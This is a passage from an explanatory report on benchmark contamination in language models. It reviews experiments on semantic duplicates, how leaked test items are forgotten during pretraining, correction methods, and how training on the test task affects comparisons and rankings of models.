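| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, compared with training on clean data. The gain was only a little larger on the items that had duplicates, at 13 to 17 points.

Qwen models trained on exact copies of benchmark items nearly memorized them, scoring 99.2% and 100%. Unexpectedly, they also improved on the held-out items about as much as they did when trained on semantic duplicates. If half of a benchmark has leaked, an auditor therefore cannot get a clean score just by dropping that half, because the leak may also have raised the score on the other half.

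### How realistic is it?

The Olmo 3 result is the least secure of the three. Halfway through training, after five passes, the model with duplicates scored 56.5% on held-out items and the clean model 57.4%. By the tenth pass, the model with duplicates had gained 5.9 points and the clean model had lost 6.4, finishing at 51%, about chance for a choice between two suspects. More than half of the gap that opened up in the second half of training therefore came from the clean model getting worse. The p-value of 0.037 does not account for this kind of drift, because the test compares the two models question by question. It measures how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it would change if someone repeated the training.

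The Qwen results are better evidence. The clean versions gained about 8 points from ordinary instruction data, and including duplicates added another 10 or 11. In Qwen3.5, the version trained with duplicates already led by 12.6 points after five passes. The similar results across three models are more convincing than any single p-value.

The experiment shows what would happen if duplicates of MuSR were as common in training data as duplicates of MBPP, but Olmo 3's training data contained no MuSR duplicates. People often write functions like those in MBPP, such as one that reverses the vowels in a word, while hardly anyone writes mysteries like MuSR's. Such mysteries would become more common in training data if a developer generated them on purpose, as many now do for other benchmarks.

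The rate may be too high even for MBPP. If 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate each of the 257 test items, about 10% of all training examples would duplicate some MBPP task, unless many duplicate several tasks. Some probably do, since short programming exercises resemble one another, but 10% is a lot for a corpus that consists mostly of other material. Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless call their estimate conservative.

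The total amount of exposure in the experiment also differs from that in real training. The models saw four duplicates per item, ten times each. At the same rate, Olmo 3's full instruction data would contain about 800 different duplicates, which could well have a stronger effect. But duplicates in pretraining may have a much weaker effect. *The Contamination Paradox* argues that leaked test items can have a strong effect in one training regime and a negligible effect in another.

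Ten points is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much a moderate number of duplicates with good solutions can raise a small model's score on a benchmark with a learnable pattern. The ZebraLogic result is enough to show that the same amount should not be subtracted from benchmark scores in general.

### What a flat control benchmark means

The claim that a gain is shallow depends on the control benchmark, and the controls in these experiments were not very good. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, whose creators described it in 2023 as too hard for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4. If a test is far too hard for a model, a modest improvement in reasoning may not show up in the score. The standard error of about 3.3 points could also hide a small gain. Olmo 3 does reasonably well on ARC-Challenge, but that benchmark tests school science, which has little to do with logic grids.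 Spiesberger and colleagues accept that an unchanged control score is only weak evidence against transfer. In the experiment with the realistic dose, Qwen3 did improve modestly on True Detective after training on MuSR duplicates.

Another worry is that the researchers used LoRA for fine-tuning in the split-half experiments. LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which might be enough to learn a template but not better reasoning. The researchers reply that this limitation applies equally to every kind of training data, so the comparisons still hold. This is a good answer for the comparison between duplicates and similar text, but it doesn't rule out LoRA as the reason for a flat control, because a method that prevented broad learning would keep the control flat in every run. The MBPP experiment is more reassuring, since it also used LoRA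 and HumanEval scores rose.

The researchers recommend that developers report a control benchmark from the same domain alongside each target benchmark. The model should score well above chance on the control. If the target score rises and the control score does not, the gain is probably shallow. This comparison takes little extra work, and readers can check it without access to the training data.

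Choosing the control is hard because scores on benchmarks for the same skill often do not rise and fall together, even when nobody has trained on duplicates. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that a mixture of pretraining data that improves scores on one benchmark often lowers them on the most similar benchmarks. Scores on some benchmarks did not follow the others in their category at all. A developer with one control could therefore mistake a real improvement for a shallow one, or pick whichever control happened to rise. Naming several controls before training would give more reliable evidence.

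### Does reinforcement learning carry further?

In all of these experiments, the model learned by imitating written solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. How far the gains from reinforcement learning generalize is still "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Training on one kind of task sometimes raises scores on another. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%, although this stage of training contained no mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small Qwen model learned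 to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and its scores on four standard mathematics benchmarks improved. The scores rose during the reinforcement stage, not during the imitation stage before it.

But transfer to mathematics may be unusually easy because models see so much mathematics in pretraining. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on different subjects and found that mathematics benefited from training in other domains, while logic and puzzle skills improved mostly from training on the same kind of task. Training on logic raised accuracy on a logic test from 21.1% to 97.7%, but training on mathematics raised it only from 21.3% to 30.3%. A developer who reported only the first result could badly mislead readers about how much the model's reasoning had improved.

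### Is broad coverage good enough?

A reader could accept all of these findings and still question whether they matter. If users mostly want help with common tasks, a developer can collect training data for each one until the model has practised most of them. Researchers call this bringing tasks "in-distribution", as opposed to getting the model to generalize to tasks unlike its training data. On this view, training on thousands of short programming exercises is a sensible way to build a model that writes short programs, and a high MBPP score afterwards is an accurate measure of that ability.

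François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, has long argued that performance on known tasks should be distinguished from the ability to adapt to new ones. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), he described language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" but added that such a curve can be tremendously useful for known tasks. In another statement, reproduced in *francois chollet on the limitations of llms in reasoning*, he wrote that the more interesting question is whether models can adapt to something new. *AI in 2025*, an editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research, says that year's progress is consistent with developers bringing more tasks in-distribution. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that about a quarter of the apparent progress was real general improvement and that the rest came from hidden contamination, optimization for benchmarks,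 and narrow training on tasks that people use.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid and make two replies. The first is that developers who shape their training data around the kinds of items in a test should tell readers, because a good score then supports a narrower conclusion. The usual justification for a test score, the theory of empirical risk minimization, assumes a fresh sample of tasks.

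Their second reply is that even very broad training coverage may not be equivalent to general ability in practice, particularly when nobody outside the company knows what it covers. Users cannot tell in advance which requests fall outside it, and even a small change to a familiar task may put it outside. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that changing the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8, although the changes may have made some tasks harder.

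The weight of the objection depends on what the benchmark is for. People need short Python functions, so a model that scores well on MBPP has a useful skill, even if that skill came from practising thousands of them. Solving MuSR's murder mysteries matters only as a sign that a model can combine scattered facts in a long text. If training raises the MuSR score without improving that ability elsewhere, users gain nothing from the higher score.

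## Does exposure still matter in very large training runs?

Ten thousand benchmark questions come to about half a million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so one leaked copy of those questions would make up about one token in 30 million. Experiments suggest that a few copies seen early in a long run are unlikely to change a model's score, but they don't support the same conclusion for copies that recur throughout training or for models that are large relative to their training data.

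### How contamination fades

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on text with benchmark questions mixed in. They pooled seven benchmarks, including MMLU, and removed near-duplicates so that seeing one question would not help with another. They held out 10,000 questions and inserted others, with their correct answers, at random positions between 4 and 144 times each. The gap in accuracy between inserted and held-out questions measures the effect of exposure.

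The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended this ratio to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

| Parameters | Held-out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
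| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies were enough to add 15 points for the two larger models. The effect also grew with model size when the amount of text stayed the same. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

Training on more text reduced the gain from repeated copies. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter but made no measurable difference at 300. Developers now usually train far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter.

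To see whether the model was forgetting the questions, the researchers inserted all the copies in one early stretch of training and then continued on new, clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still had an advantage on every group of inserted questions. After 12.5 billion, it had none, even on the questions with 144 copies. But when the clean text was the same 100 million tokens shown repeatedly, the model kept part of its advantage in predicting the inserted questions.

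A larger model behaved similarly. The researchers took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks into its training data. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an update that directly remains in the parameters after T steps is

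(1 − γλ)ᵀ.

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. The smallest model forgot faster in tests than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate how much large models forget. They concluded that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and the largest Llama 3 the first 10%. Leaked questions could still affect Llama 3's results, because developers shuffle their data and most copies of a leaked question would fall in the other 90%.

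In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tested this more realistic case, with copies spread over the whole run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per parameter, and ran ten experiments within that run to save compute. In one experiment, they repeated benchmark questions between 4 and 144 times. Four copies gave an advantage of about 1 point, and 144 copies gave 19 points. The effect of 144 copies can therefore disappear when a long stretch of clean text follows them, but still be present when the copies continue until the end of training.

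### Evidence for strong effects

The most striking evidence that exposure still matters comes from machine translation. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, and inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of a translation test. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a model's translation and a reference translation from 0 to 100. When the inserted text contained both the original sentence and its translation, scores rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. Little of this gain came from better translation, since gains on the contaminated test exceeded those on the next year's clean test by up to 26 points.

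These results conflict less with the forgetting experiments than they seem to. Both models were trained on the same text, so the smaller one had 325 tokens per parameter and the larger one only about 41. That put the larger model close to the range in which Bordt and colleagues also found strong effects. The comparison shows that a larger model memorizes more from the same corpus, but not that the effect keeps growing when developers increase the corpus along with the model. Kocyigit and colleagues also caution that the trend may not hold beyond 8 billion parameters.

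They also found that early copies caused the largest immediate jump but a smaller final gain than late copies. Copies spread evenly through training produced the largest final gain. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect when questions were spread evenly.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, got a slightly different result. They trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one on the same text with inserted passages and test items. When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that saw them throughout training. The three studies agree that early copies have the least effect, but they disagree about whether late or evenly spread copies have the most.

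The Hubble models also show dilution at a larger scale. An 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of the same inserted text when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Yet in the shorter runs, a single inserted copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

Tasks that require a long written answer seem to need more copies in the training data before scores rise. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, into the training data of small models. Up to ten copies barely changed the share of problems solved, while around 100 copies raised it close to the maximum. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be more than 200,000 copies, which no accidental leak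 would produce.

### Capacity and incentive

*The Contamination Paradox*, a workshop paper from December 2025, offers an explanation for both sets of results. It proposes that how much a model memorizes a test set depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and on what the paper calls its incentive. The incentive is how much memorizing the test set would lower the loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. The incentive depends on the dose, the share of training tokens that come from the benchmark.

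Suppose a benchmark has 1 million tokens, and memorizing it would lower the loss on each token by 2 units. Memorizing it would then lower the average training loss by twice the dose, which is the benchmark's share of all training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Copies | Dose | Average loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 10 | 0.05% | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10 | 0.005% | 0.0001 |
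| 1 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.05% | 0.001 |
| 8 billion | 200 billion | 10 | 0.005% | 0.0001 |

Training on ten times as much text cuts the saving to a tenth, so the second model should memorize less than the first. Including ten times as many copies restores the saving. The saving is the same for the fourth model as for the second, but the fourth has more capacity, so it should memorize more. Kocyigit and colleagues found this pattern in translation.

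The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how large a leak would have to be in a very large run. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies of 10,000 questions in 15.5 billion tokens would be a dose of about 0.013%. Reaching that dose in 15 trillion tokens would take nearly 4,000 copies. A much larger model would respond to a smaller dose, but experiments that stop at 8 billion parameters cannot show how much smaller.

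How much a model memorizes depends on when it sees the data, as well as on dose and model size. The Hubble models with early and late insertions had the same dose and the same number of parameters, but memorized very different amounts.

### Forgotten items can come back

Most of these studies tested base models, but the models people use have been trained further. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether contamination still affects scores after such training. They continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items in the first 2 billion. Scores rose sharply and then fell back to about the level of models that had not seen the items.

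The researchers then trained both versions further on clean data, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The contaminated versions regained a lead, usually of 2 to 4 points. After fine-tuning, the lead appeared only on the leaked benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning, a smaller lead also appeared on related benchmarks that had not leaked.

A lead of 2 points on GSM8K's thousand or so test questions is about one standard error, so no single comparison is convincing. The pattern across models is better evidence, although the researchers did not repeat the training runs to measure chance variation between them. If the pattern holds, contamination may still have an effect even when a contaminated base model scores the same as a clean one.

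### Measuring the effect by adding known items

A developer who suspects that test items leaked into the training data could try to subtract the effect from the score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose preparing for this before training. The developer inserts a few test items into the training data a known number of times and keeps others out. After training, the developer compares how well the model predicts the two groups and uses the comparison to estimate the probability that any other item was in the training data.

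A simple correction gives less weight to items that were probably in the training data. This works if the leaked items are typical. If they were unusually hard, removing them leaves a test that is too easy. A second method therefore also estimates whether the model would have answered each item correctly without the leak, using another language model to judge difficulty. If c is the probability of contamination, p the probability of a correct answer without it, and y the actual result (1 or 0), the item counts as

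c × p + (1 − c) × y.

With c = 0.9 and p = 0.4, a correct answer scores 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points instead of 1.

Wei, Li and colleagues tested both methods on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. They simulated 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked, and treated the clean twin's score as the true score. The table shows the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points.

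| Leaked items | No correction | Weighting only | Both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium difficulty, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

For random leaks with many copies, the second method removes most of the error. A single copy is almost impossible to detect, but it also inflates the score very little. For easy items, the correction made the score much less accurate, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway and the uncorrected score was nearly right. Developers usually will not know which kind of item has leaked, so applying the correction is risky.

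Spiking with ten items was enough to calibrate the contamination estimate, and inserted Wikipedia passages often worked about as well as test items. The difficulty estimate requires several hundred clean items. The method works only if the developer is willing to plan for it before training, and the simulation covers only exact copies. If a leak also raises scores on items that did not leak, Wei, Li and colleagues count that as generalization and do not correct for it. Their method would therefore not remove a shallow gain like the one on MuSR's held-out mysteries from the score.

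### Why similar tasks are harder to dilute

Almost all of this evidence concerns word-for-word copies. In the few pretraining experiments with reworded items, memorized text did not help much. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained Hubble models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and the models still failed on the originals. When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reworded the MATH problems, their contaminated models solved almost none of the new versions.

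These results may not carry over to stronger models. The MATH models were tiny, and the Hubble models in the paraphrase test were trained on only 100 billion tokens. Bordt and colleagues left reworded items out of their experiments because they expected small models to be worse at using related text. They point to an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained more than 20 points from training on reworded questions. In fine-tuning experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, semantic duplicates also raised scores when mixed into ordinary data at a realistic rate.

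Task-similar data is also far more plentiful than leaked questions. Instruction data made up 3.5% of the first training phase of Soofi S, more than 250 times the share of the four copies in the example above. Not all of it resembles a benchmark, but developers choose how much to include. If they double the corpus and keep the same mixture, instruction data keeps its share, while the share of a leaked test set halves.

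Much of this data also comes late in training. Its share of Soofi S's training data more than doubled in the second phase, and models don't train on trillions of tokens of other text after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Finally, a model can forget every individual exercise and still keep the procedure they share, because it practises that procedure again with each new exercise of the same kind. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw a benefit of this sort when they took a partly trained Olmo 2 and briefly continued its training on text that was about 1% answers to ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points.

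## How much of newer models' lead comes from training on the test task?

By 2024, new base models scored well above older ones on MMLU and GSM8K, even when both had used the same amount of pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this lead almost vanished after they trained every model on the same task data. Task-similar data can therefore account for most of the lead. Whether the newer models also had a real advantage is harder to settle, because training on the task can teach a weaker model something that a stronger one had already learned in pretraining.

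### Comparing models at equal compute

The researchers tested 56 base models, from a Pythia with 70 million parameters to a Llama 2 with 70 billion. They chose only models whose developers had published the number of training tokens, which is needed to estimate pretraining compute, and whose technical reports mentioned no fine-tuning. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report instruction data and similar practices in pretraining. Twenty date from 2024, including Llama 3 8B and the Gemma and Qwen 1.5 families, and almost all the others are older.

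A plain comparison of average scores would be unfair, because many of the older models are tiny. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that estimates the newer models' lead at equal compute:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

The table explains each symbol, with invented values for a four-option benchmark. Logarithms are to base 10, so log C is 23 for a model with 10²³ FLOPs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
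|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy, in per cent | To be predicted |
| r | Accuracy from guessing | 25 |
| C | Pretraining compute | 10²³ FLOPs |
| c_e | Point of emergence, as a logarithm | 22 |
| α | Points gained for each tenfold increase in compute beyond c_e | 15 |
| N | 1 for a newer model, 0 for an older one | 0 or 1 |
| θ | Average lead of newer models at equal compute | 7 |
| ε | Random noise | 0 |

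For an older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, the formula gives 15 × (23 − 22) + 0 + 25 = 40%, and for a newer model with the same compute, it gives 15 + 7 + 25 = 47%. An older model would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, or three times the compute, to reach 47%. An older model with only 10²¹ FLOPs is below the point of emergence, so the "max" sets the first term to zero and the prediction is 25%, the level of guessing.

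In the real data, θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and both were statistically significant. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in scores. Moving the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

Models from the same family resemble one another, so the researchers treated each family as a group when they calculated significance. The 20 models from 2024 come from only about eight families, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would.

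### The same practice for every model

The researchers could not tell how much task-similar data each model had been trained on, because most developers had not published their training data. Retraining all 56 models on the same text would have cost far too much. Instead, they trained every model further on so much task-similar data that earlier differences in exposure should no longer matter.

The training data for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. The data for GSM8K was about 600,000 examples from two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. Each model made three passes through its data, and even the mathematics data came to only 600 million tokens over those passes, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2.

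After this fine-tuning, the differences between newer and older models on MMLU and GSM8K were small and not significant, with the newer models 0.5 points behind on MMLU. Some older models that had been guessing gained more than ten points. Most newer models improved comparatively little, as one would expect if they had already trained on similar data.

Poor fine-tuning of the newer models could have produced the same result. Fine-tuning with the standard settings lowered accuracy for several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a lower learning rate for those. In a check that deliberately favoured the newer models, they gave each one the best of five learning rates on MMLU and kept the original settings for the older models. The newer models' lead rose from −0.5 to +0.5 points, which is still close to zero.

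### Recreating the lead

If training on task data explains the newer models' lead, then older models given that training should gain a similar lead over older models without it. The researchers took the older models with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the compute of the smallest newer model, and fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data for one pass. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outperformed the older ones. The slightly larger gap makes sense because all the copies had been trained on task data, whereas perhaps not all of the newer models had.

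They then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on the task data, and the difference disappeared. This is an important test of the method because the researchers knew that the copies' only advantage was practice.

They also trained a classifier to predict whether a model was old or new from its compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, compared with 50% for random guessing. After they fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 examples, the classifier was right only about 52% of the time on either benchmark. The drop on GSM8K is substantial, but the MMLU comparison is not very informative because the classifier was only modestly better than chance to begin with.

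### Same questions, different format

Leaked test questions could also have given newer models a lead. To separate the effect of leaks from that of practice with the format, the researchers used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. Both have four possible answers per question, but testers usually score them by cloze evaluation, which doesn't require the model to match an answer to a letter. For the photosynthesis question from the first section, the tester would give the model the question without the options, calculate the probability the model assigns to "Nucleus", "Chloroplast", "Vacuole" and "Cell wall" as continuations, and take the most likely one as its answer.

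| Test | Newer models' lead at equal compute |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Large, about as on MMLU |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning | No significant lead |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points |
| MMLU, cloze | Small, not significant |

The questions were the same in both formats, but the newer models led only when they had to choose a letter. The researchers conclude that these models were better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily encode more knowledge.

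The cloze result alone does not quite rule out leaks. A leaked copy that lists the options and gives the answer as a letter might help a model only in the multiple-choice version. The fine-tuning result makes this explanation less plausible, because the newer models' lead did not survive the fine-tuning. A lead caused by memorization should have survived, since practice on other questions could not have given the older models memorized answers.

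A model can score poorly on a test because it lacks practice with the format, even if it has learned much of the material. All the Pythia models scored close to chance on the standard MMLU test, so it was unclear whether making them larger had helped. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with compute along much the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The practice set of about 30 million tokens was hardly enough to teach them law, medicine and dozens of other subjects, so they must have learned many of the answers before fine-tuning.

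There is no equivalent test for GSM8K, where the lead was much larger, because its questions have no answer options to remove. They are word problems that take several steps of reasoning to solve. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of such problems may have learned to lay out its answers properly, but it has probably also become better at school mathematics. While the MMLU lead was mostly a matter of format, the GSM8K lead may well have reflected a real skill that developers had taught on purpose and that other models could acquire with little training.

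### Rankings and progress per unit of compute

Equal fine-tuning also changed which models looked best. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia at any given level of compute. Afterwards, none of the three families stood out. Across all 56 models, the average change in GSM8K rank was 7.7 places and the largest was 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

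To measure overall progress, the researchers plotted the highest accuracy any model had achieved at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models. The area between the two lines shows how much the newer models improved on the best earlier results. After the adjustment, this area shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

This measures progress per unit of pretraining compute, but users care about other things too. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B and was trained with about the same compute (7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs against 8.4 × 10²³). But its developers spent that compute on more text instead of a larger model, so it has about a ninth of the parameters and is much cheaper to run and fine-tune.

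The comparison may hide some real progress in training. According to the Chinchilla study, a small model trained on so much text should do worse than a larger one trained with the same compute at the recommended ratio of text to parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues find it noteworthy that the newer models kept up anyway. Better data or training methods may have made up for the inefficient ratio. In that case, θ would be zero because the improvements and the inefficiency cancelled out.

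### Does equal fine-tuning hide real progress?

Showing that training on the test task *caused* newer models' lead takes more assumptions than showing that the lead disappears after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out these assumptions in an appendix. In their causal model, a model's date affects how much compute its developers used and how much they trained on the test task. More compute may also mean more test-task training, because a bigger corpus contains more of every kind of data. All three factors can affect accuracy. Fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of test-task training, so any remaining difference in accuracy at equal compute should come from other improvements.

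This reasoning is valid only if fine-tuning after pretraining has about the same effect as including task data during pretraining. The classifier experiment supports this assumption, since fine-tuned older models looked much like newer ones. The reasoning also requires that the effects add, and that accuracy is piecewise linear in the logarithm of compute, with bends only at 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs.

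Finally, practice must reach saturation, meaning that after enough fine-tuning, a model no longer benefits from a head start. The researchers cite the fact that older models caught up as evidence, but this is partly circular, because the assumption is meant to explain that same result. The experiment with the fine-tuned copies is better evidence, because their head start was known and it disappeared.

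With these assumptions, the researchers divided the lead into two parts. The table gives accuracy points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Part of the lead | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through training on the test task | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Through anything else | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The second row shows that other improvements can explain little of newer models' lead on MMLU. The GSM8K estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a remaining lead of about 6 points, almost a third of the original 19.

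A more basic problem is that the first row measures how much less the newer models gained from fine-tuning, and they would also have gained less if they had learned the same skill in some other way. Suppose one developer trains a model on good mathematics textbooks, chosen without regard to GSM8K, and it becomes good at word problems. Another developer's model was trained on few textbooks and does badly. If both are then fine-tuned on 600,000 problems, the second may catch up. The adjustment would then attribute the first model's lead to training on the test task, even though that lead reflected a real and perhaps broader ability.

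Fine-tuning every model equally on the test task therefore separates advantages that a model can gain from a little practice from those it can't, but it doesn't show which skills are real. Models trained with more compute still score higher after fine-tuning, and a general improvement in how well models learn would probably still raise scores too.

One robustness check can be interpreted in two ways. When the researchers divided the models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This lead also disappeared after fine-tuning. The researchers take this as support, because several of the older Chinese developers may have included task data early. A sceptic could reply that the method seems to remove any lead it is applied to, and ask for a case where a lead survives.

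### Harder benchmarks

The researchers found two such cases when they tested their models on five more benchmarks from the second version of Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The leaderboard's creators had replaced the old benchmarks partly because of contamination. The researchers reused the models they had already fine-tuned, without collecting new practice data. Scores vary less on hard benchmarks, so the table gives the initial lead as a share of the gap between the best and worst models.

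| Benchmark | Initial lead | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0% | Not significant |
| MMLU | 15.3% | Not significant |
| GPQA | 14.5% | At most 0.2 points, not significant |
| MuSR | 12.1% | At most 0.2 points, not significant |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 9.7% | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MMLU-Pro | 13.7% | 2.4 points, significant |
| MATH, hardest level | 10.0% | Over 1 point, significant |

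The leaderboard's creators considered GPQA and MuSR unlikely to be contaminated, because access to GPQA's questions was restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both, but the lead vanished after training on general multiple-choice questions. So using new or restricted questions does not remove the advantage a model gets from training on the format.

On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning removed only 19% of the newer models' lead, and on the hardest MATH problems only 33%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data did not match these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, but most of the practice questions had four, so the models were rarely trained on answer letters beyond D. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. For MATH, they suspect the heavy use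 of formula notation, but they did not test this explanation.

Newer models may also have been somewhat better at difficult problems. Removing six wrong options makes a question easier as well as more familiar, so the experiment does not clearly favour either explanation. The lead nearly disappears on MMLU and GSM8K, but not on every benchmark.

The result may not hold for today's models either. The 56 models date from March 2021 to June 2024, before reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became standard. The researchers report similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models from the same period, but those too are small by current standards. Developers now train on so much task data that it would be hard to repeat a comparison between models with and without it. In 2026, it is more relevant to ask how much competing models differ in the amount and type of task data they were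 trained on.

### From two benchmarks to 24

Later work by the same group looked at rankings across many more tasks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They first tested each model as it was. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy on each benchmark's training set and tested that copy on that benchmark's test set, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

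The study used Kendall's τ to measure how closely benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. For two benchmarks, τ is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Agreement between rankings (average τ) | Models as they are | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
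| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Text prediction and benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

A τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank the same model higher in 76% of model pairs. After fine-tuning, this rose to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA both test math word problems, but without fine-tuning, their rankings agreed little more than those of two benchmarks picked at random.

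The last row concerns perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The researchers measured it on texts from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. Among base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning well, with a τ of 0.78. This partly answers the objection that fine-tuning erases real differences, because a measurement taken beforehand on unrelated text should not have predicted the rankings if fine-tuning had merely reshuffled the models. For instruction-tuned models, the τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

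Zhang and colleagues also asked how well a single number per model could summarize all the scores. The best such number accounted for 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Among Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93%. The researchers suggest that much of what looks like specialization comes from differences in how much the models had practiced the tasks. The number also rises with pretraining compute, which suggests that part of the agreement between tests reflects differences in scale. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest would outscore the smallest on most reasonable tests. Measuring agreement among models of similar size would be a stricter check.

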